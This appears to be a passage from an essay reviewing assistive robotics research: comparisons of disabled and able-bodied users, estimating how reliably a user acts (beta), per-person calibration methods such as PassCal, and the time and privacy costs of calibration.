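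Other comparisons measured speed. *User Based Development and Test of the EXOTIC Exoskeleton* compared able-bodied people with three people with tetraplegia as they used a tongue-controlled arm exoskeleton. The users with tetraplegia took an average of 55.4 seconds to pick up a bottle and bring it to the face, against 38.7 for the able-bodied group. They took between 21% and 52% longer on three other tasks. But *Eyes-Free Tongue Gesture and Tongue Joystick Control*, a case study of one user of the same exoskeleton, found a gap of only 5.6% on a drinking task (90.4 seconds against 85.6). These studies had too few users to establish a typical gap, and they don't show whether the software or the physical fit of the device caused the differences.

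Studies of robot-assisted feeding sometimes begin with able-bodied people too. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) tested its system on nine able-bodied people, then on eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves, and concluded that it was safe and easy to use. *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) showed people videos of a robot picking up food. Viewers with mobility impairments rated it lower than able-bodied viewers did on practicality and on whether they would use it again, though they still preferred it to the alternatives. The sample was very small and nobody was fed, but the result is a reason not to rely on able-bodied people's opinions.

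Even disabled users don't always prefer the assistance that improves their performance. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to get a drink and make popcorn. Participants steered the arm near an object and could then tap a screen to have it finish the movement. With this shared control, they succeeded more often, took less time and had a lower workload than with manual control. Everyone used manual control second, so practice probably didn't cause the improvement. Yet only six preferred shared control, five preferred manual control and one had no preference.

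### Estimating beta during use

One way to handle an unfamiliar user is to let the system estimate how well its model fits. Instead of fixing β (how reliably people choose the better option) in advance, the system can hold a joint belief about the goal and β, and update both after each action:

new b(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) × P(a | s, θ, β)

If the person keeps doing things that are unlikely under every goal, the system assigns more probability to low values of β and treats each action as weaker evidence about the goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for robots that move near people. A low β makes the person's predicted path less certain, so the robot stays farther away. Also in 2018, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues applied the idea to robot arms that people correct by hand, so that an arm learns less from a push that none of its possible goals explains well.

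In the tremor example, suppose the system initially assigns a 90% chance to the user being steady (β = 2.2, which means 90% of pushes go the right way) and a 10% chance to the user being unsteady (β = 0.4, or 60%). The user then pushes left six times and right four times. A system with β fixed at 2.2 would put the chance that the user wants the cup at 98.8%. The system that also estimates β puts the chance that the user is unsteady at 78% and the chance that the user wants the cup at only 76%, so it waits.

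The drawback of waiting is that this person may now need dozens of pushes before the arm helps. The people whose behavior fits the model worst get the slowest help, and they may benefit most from it. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* reports on two people who controlled a prosthetic arm with brain signals. The first completed 78% of trials with shared control and 22% without it. The second completed 46% with shared control and none without it. A system that withheld help whenever it was unsure might be of no use to the second person.

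When the system is unsure, the designer can have it move slowly toward a point between the cup and the bowl, or ask which one the person wants. Either is more useful than doing nothing. The right threshold also depends on the task, because reaching for the wrong cup matters much less than spilling hot soup.

Estimating β also can't detect every mismatch. In the ramp example, the wheelchair user always does what the system predicts, so β stays high and the system keeps relying on the wrong explanation. A low β shows that the model fits badly, but not why. An arm might discount pushes from someone who needs the cup near their one working hand, because none of the goals in its model represents this need.

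### Learning how one person differs

A system can avoid some of this caution by learning about the individual. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, distinguish the command a person intends from the one the device measures. To learn how the two differ for each user, the system shows a command such as "Soft Puff" on a screen, asks the person to perform it and records what the sensor detects. It then estimates the intended action a from the measured command m:

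P(a | m) ∝ P(a) Σ P(m | i) P(i | a), summing over every command i the person might have intended

The system can interpret the same measurement differently for two people. Suppose a soft puff moves the arm forward, a hard puff switches modes, and the sensor registers a hard puff. Based on the task so far, there is a 90% chance that the person wanted to move forward. If calibration showed that the sensor registers 30% of this person's soft puffs and 95% of their hard puffs as hard, there is a 74% chance that they meant a soft one. For someone with only 3% of soft puffs registered as hard and the other figures unchanged, the chance is 22%.

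The assistance system intervenes only when it is fairly certain, either by blocking the user's command or by replacing it with the one it infers the user intended. Otherwise it passes the command on unchanged. In a test with 10 people, this reduced the time taken, the number of mode switches and users' frustration.

*Passable for Whom?* applies personal calibration to predicting whether a particular person could get past a sidewalk barrier. All 135 mobility-aid users in its data judged the same 50 scenes, which makes it possible to separate differences between people from differences between places. The method, PassCal, starts with a prediction for everyone who uses the same aid, then adjusts it for each person using a few of their own answers about other scenes.

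Part of the adjustment concerns what matters to the person, such as narrow sidewalks or damaged surfaces. The rest concerns how they answer:

q(c) ∝ exp(β_p log P(c) + o_c)

P(c) is the group model's probability for answer c ("yes", "unsure" or "no"), o_c reflects how readily the person gives that answer, and β_p measures how consistent they are compared with the group. If the group model gives 60% yes, 10% unsure and 30% no, the probabilities for a person with β_p = 0.5 and no other adjustment become 47%, 19% and 33%.

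The researchers tested PassCal on people and scenes it hadn't seen. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what the person answered. A perfect score is 0, and giving each of the three answers a probability of one third scores 0.67.

| Method | No answers | 8 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassCal | 0.550 | 0.479 | 0.457 |
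| Answering style only, ignoring the image | 0.583 | 0.521 | 0.503 |
| Separate model fitted only to the person's answers | – | 0.550 | 0.521 |

Eight answers improved predictions for 68% of people, and 20 improved them for 79%. The gain was about four times as large for the quarter of people who disagreed most with others as for the half who disagreed least. This reverses the usual pattern, in which better training mainly benefits the majority. Much of the gain came from learning how strict each person was.

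A model fitted only to the person's own eight answers did no better than PassCal did without them. Personal calibration therefore still needs data from other people, so it can't make up for a group's absence from that data. A vision-language model given the eight answers in its prompt also did poorly, with a score of 0.562.

PassCal can also label a scene "passable", "blocked" or "depends on you", with limits on how often it is wrong. The researchers set one limit so that, on average across people, the system would label no more than 5% of scenes passable when the person would say no. A separate 5% limit covers scenes it wrongly labels blocked. Within these limits, eight answers raised the share of scenes that got a definite label from 27% to 42%.

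The limit counts errors as a share of all scenes, so it is weaker than it may sound. When the system labeled a scene "passable", the person disagreed 13.6% of the time. This figure was 29% for scooter users and 11% for people with canes or walkers.

Developers could set a separate limit for each type of aid, but they would need enough people to do so. With n people to calibrate the system, the method requires

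(n × average error + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

With 19 people, this allows no errors, and with fewer it can't be met. All the judgments are also about photographs, so nobody has tested whether the predictions match what people can do on the street.

### Time, privacy and strangers

Teaching PassCal seems to take little time. The 8,883 answers represent about 56 hours of people's time, or 23 seconds each, so eight answers would take about three minutes. Teaching an assistive robot may take longer, and a calibration done on a morning when the person feels well could be wrong by evening. Nejati Javaremi and Argall note that the help a person needs can change during the day with pain or fatigue, and over months with rehabilitation or illness.

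Users can do some of the adjusting themselves. In the 2016 study by Gopinath and colleagues, 4 people with spinal cord injuries and 13 without set a robot arm's level of assistance with requests such as "more" or "a little less". All 17 found a setting they were satisfied with, and some chose more control over better performance. Adjusting by request takes little effort and captures preferences that a measure of speed would miss. But it only changes how much the arm helps, so it won't correct a wrong guess about the user's goal.

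Personal calibration also creates sensitive data. *Passable for Whom?* warns that calibration settings reveal which mobility aid a person uses and what they can tolerate, and recommends keeping them on the person's own device. A record of someone's joystick errors over several months could reveal that a tremor is getting worse. Storing the data locally reduces this risk but makes it harder for developers to find out whom their system serves badly.

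None of this helps a pedestrian whom a self-driving car meets once, because only the people a system serves have the opportunity to teach it. Without answers from the person, PassCal falls back on its prediction for the group, and a car would first have to recognize which mobility aid the person uses. Pedestrians could broadcast a personal profile from their phones, but they would have to disclose a disability to every passing car, and those without a phone would get no protection.

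Estimating β is better suited to strangers because it needs only their observed behavior. If someone in a wheelchair starts rolling backward when the model predicted forward movement, the car can treat its forecast as unreliable and slow down. The burden then falls mainly on the passengers, who arrive a little later, rather than on the person whose movement the model failed to predict.
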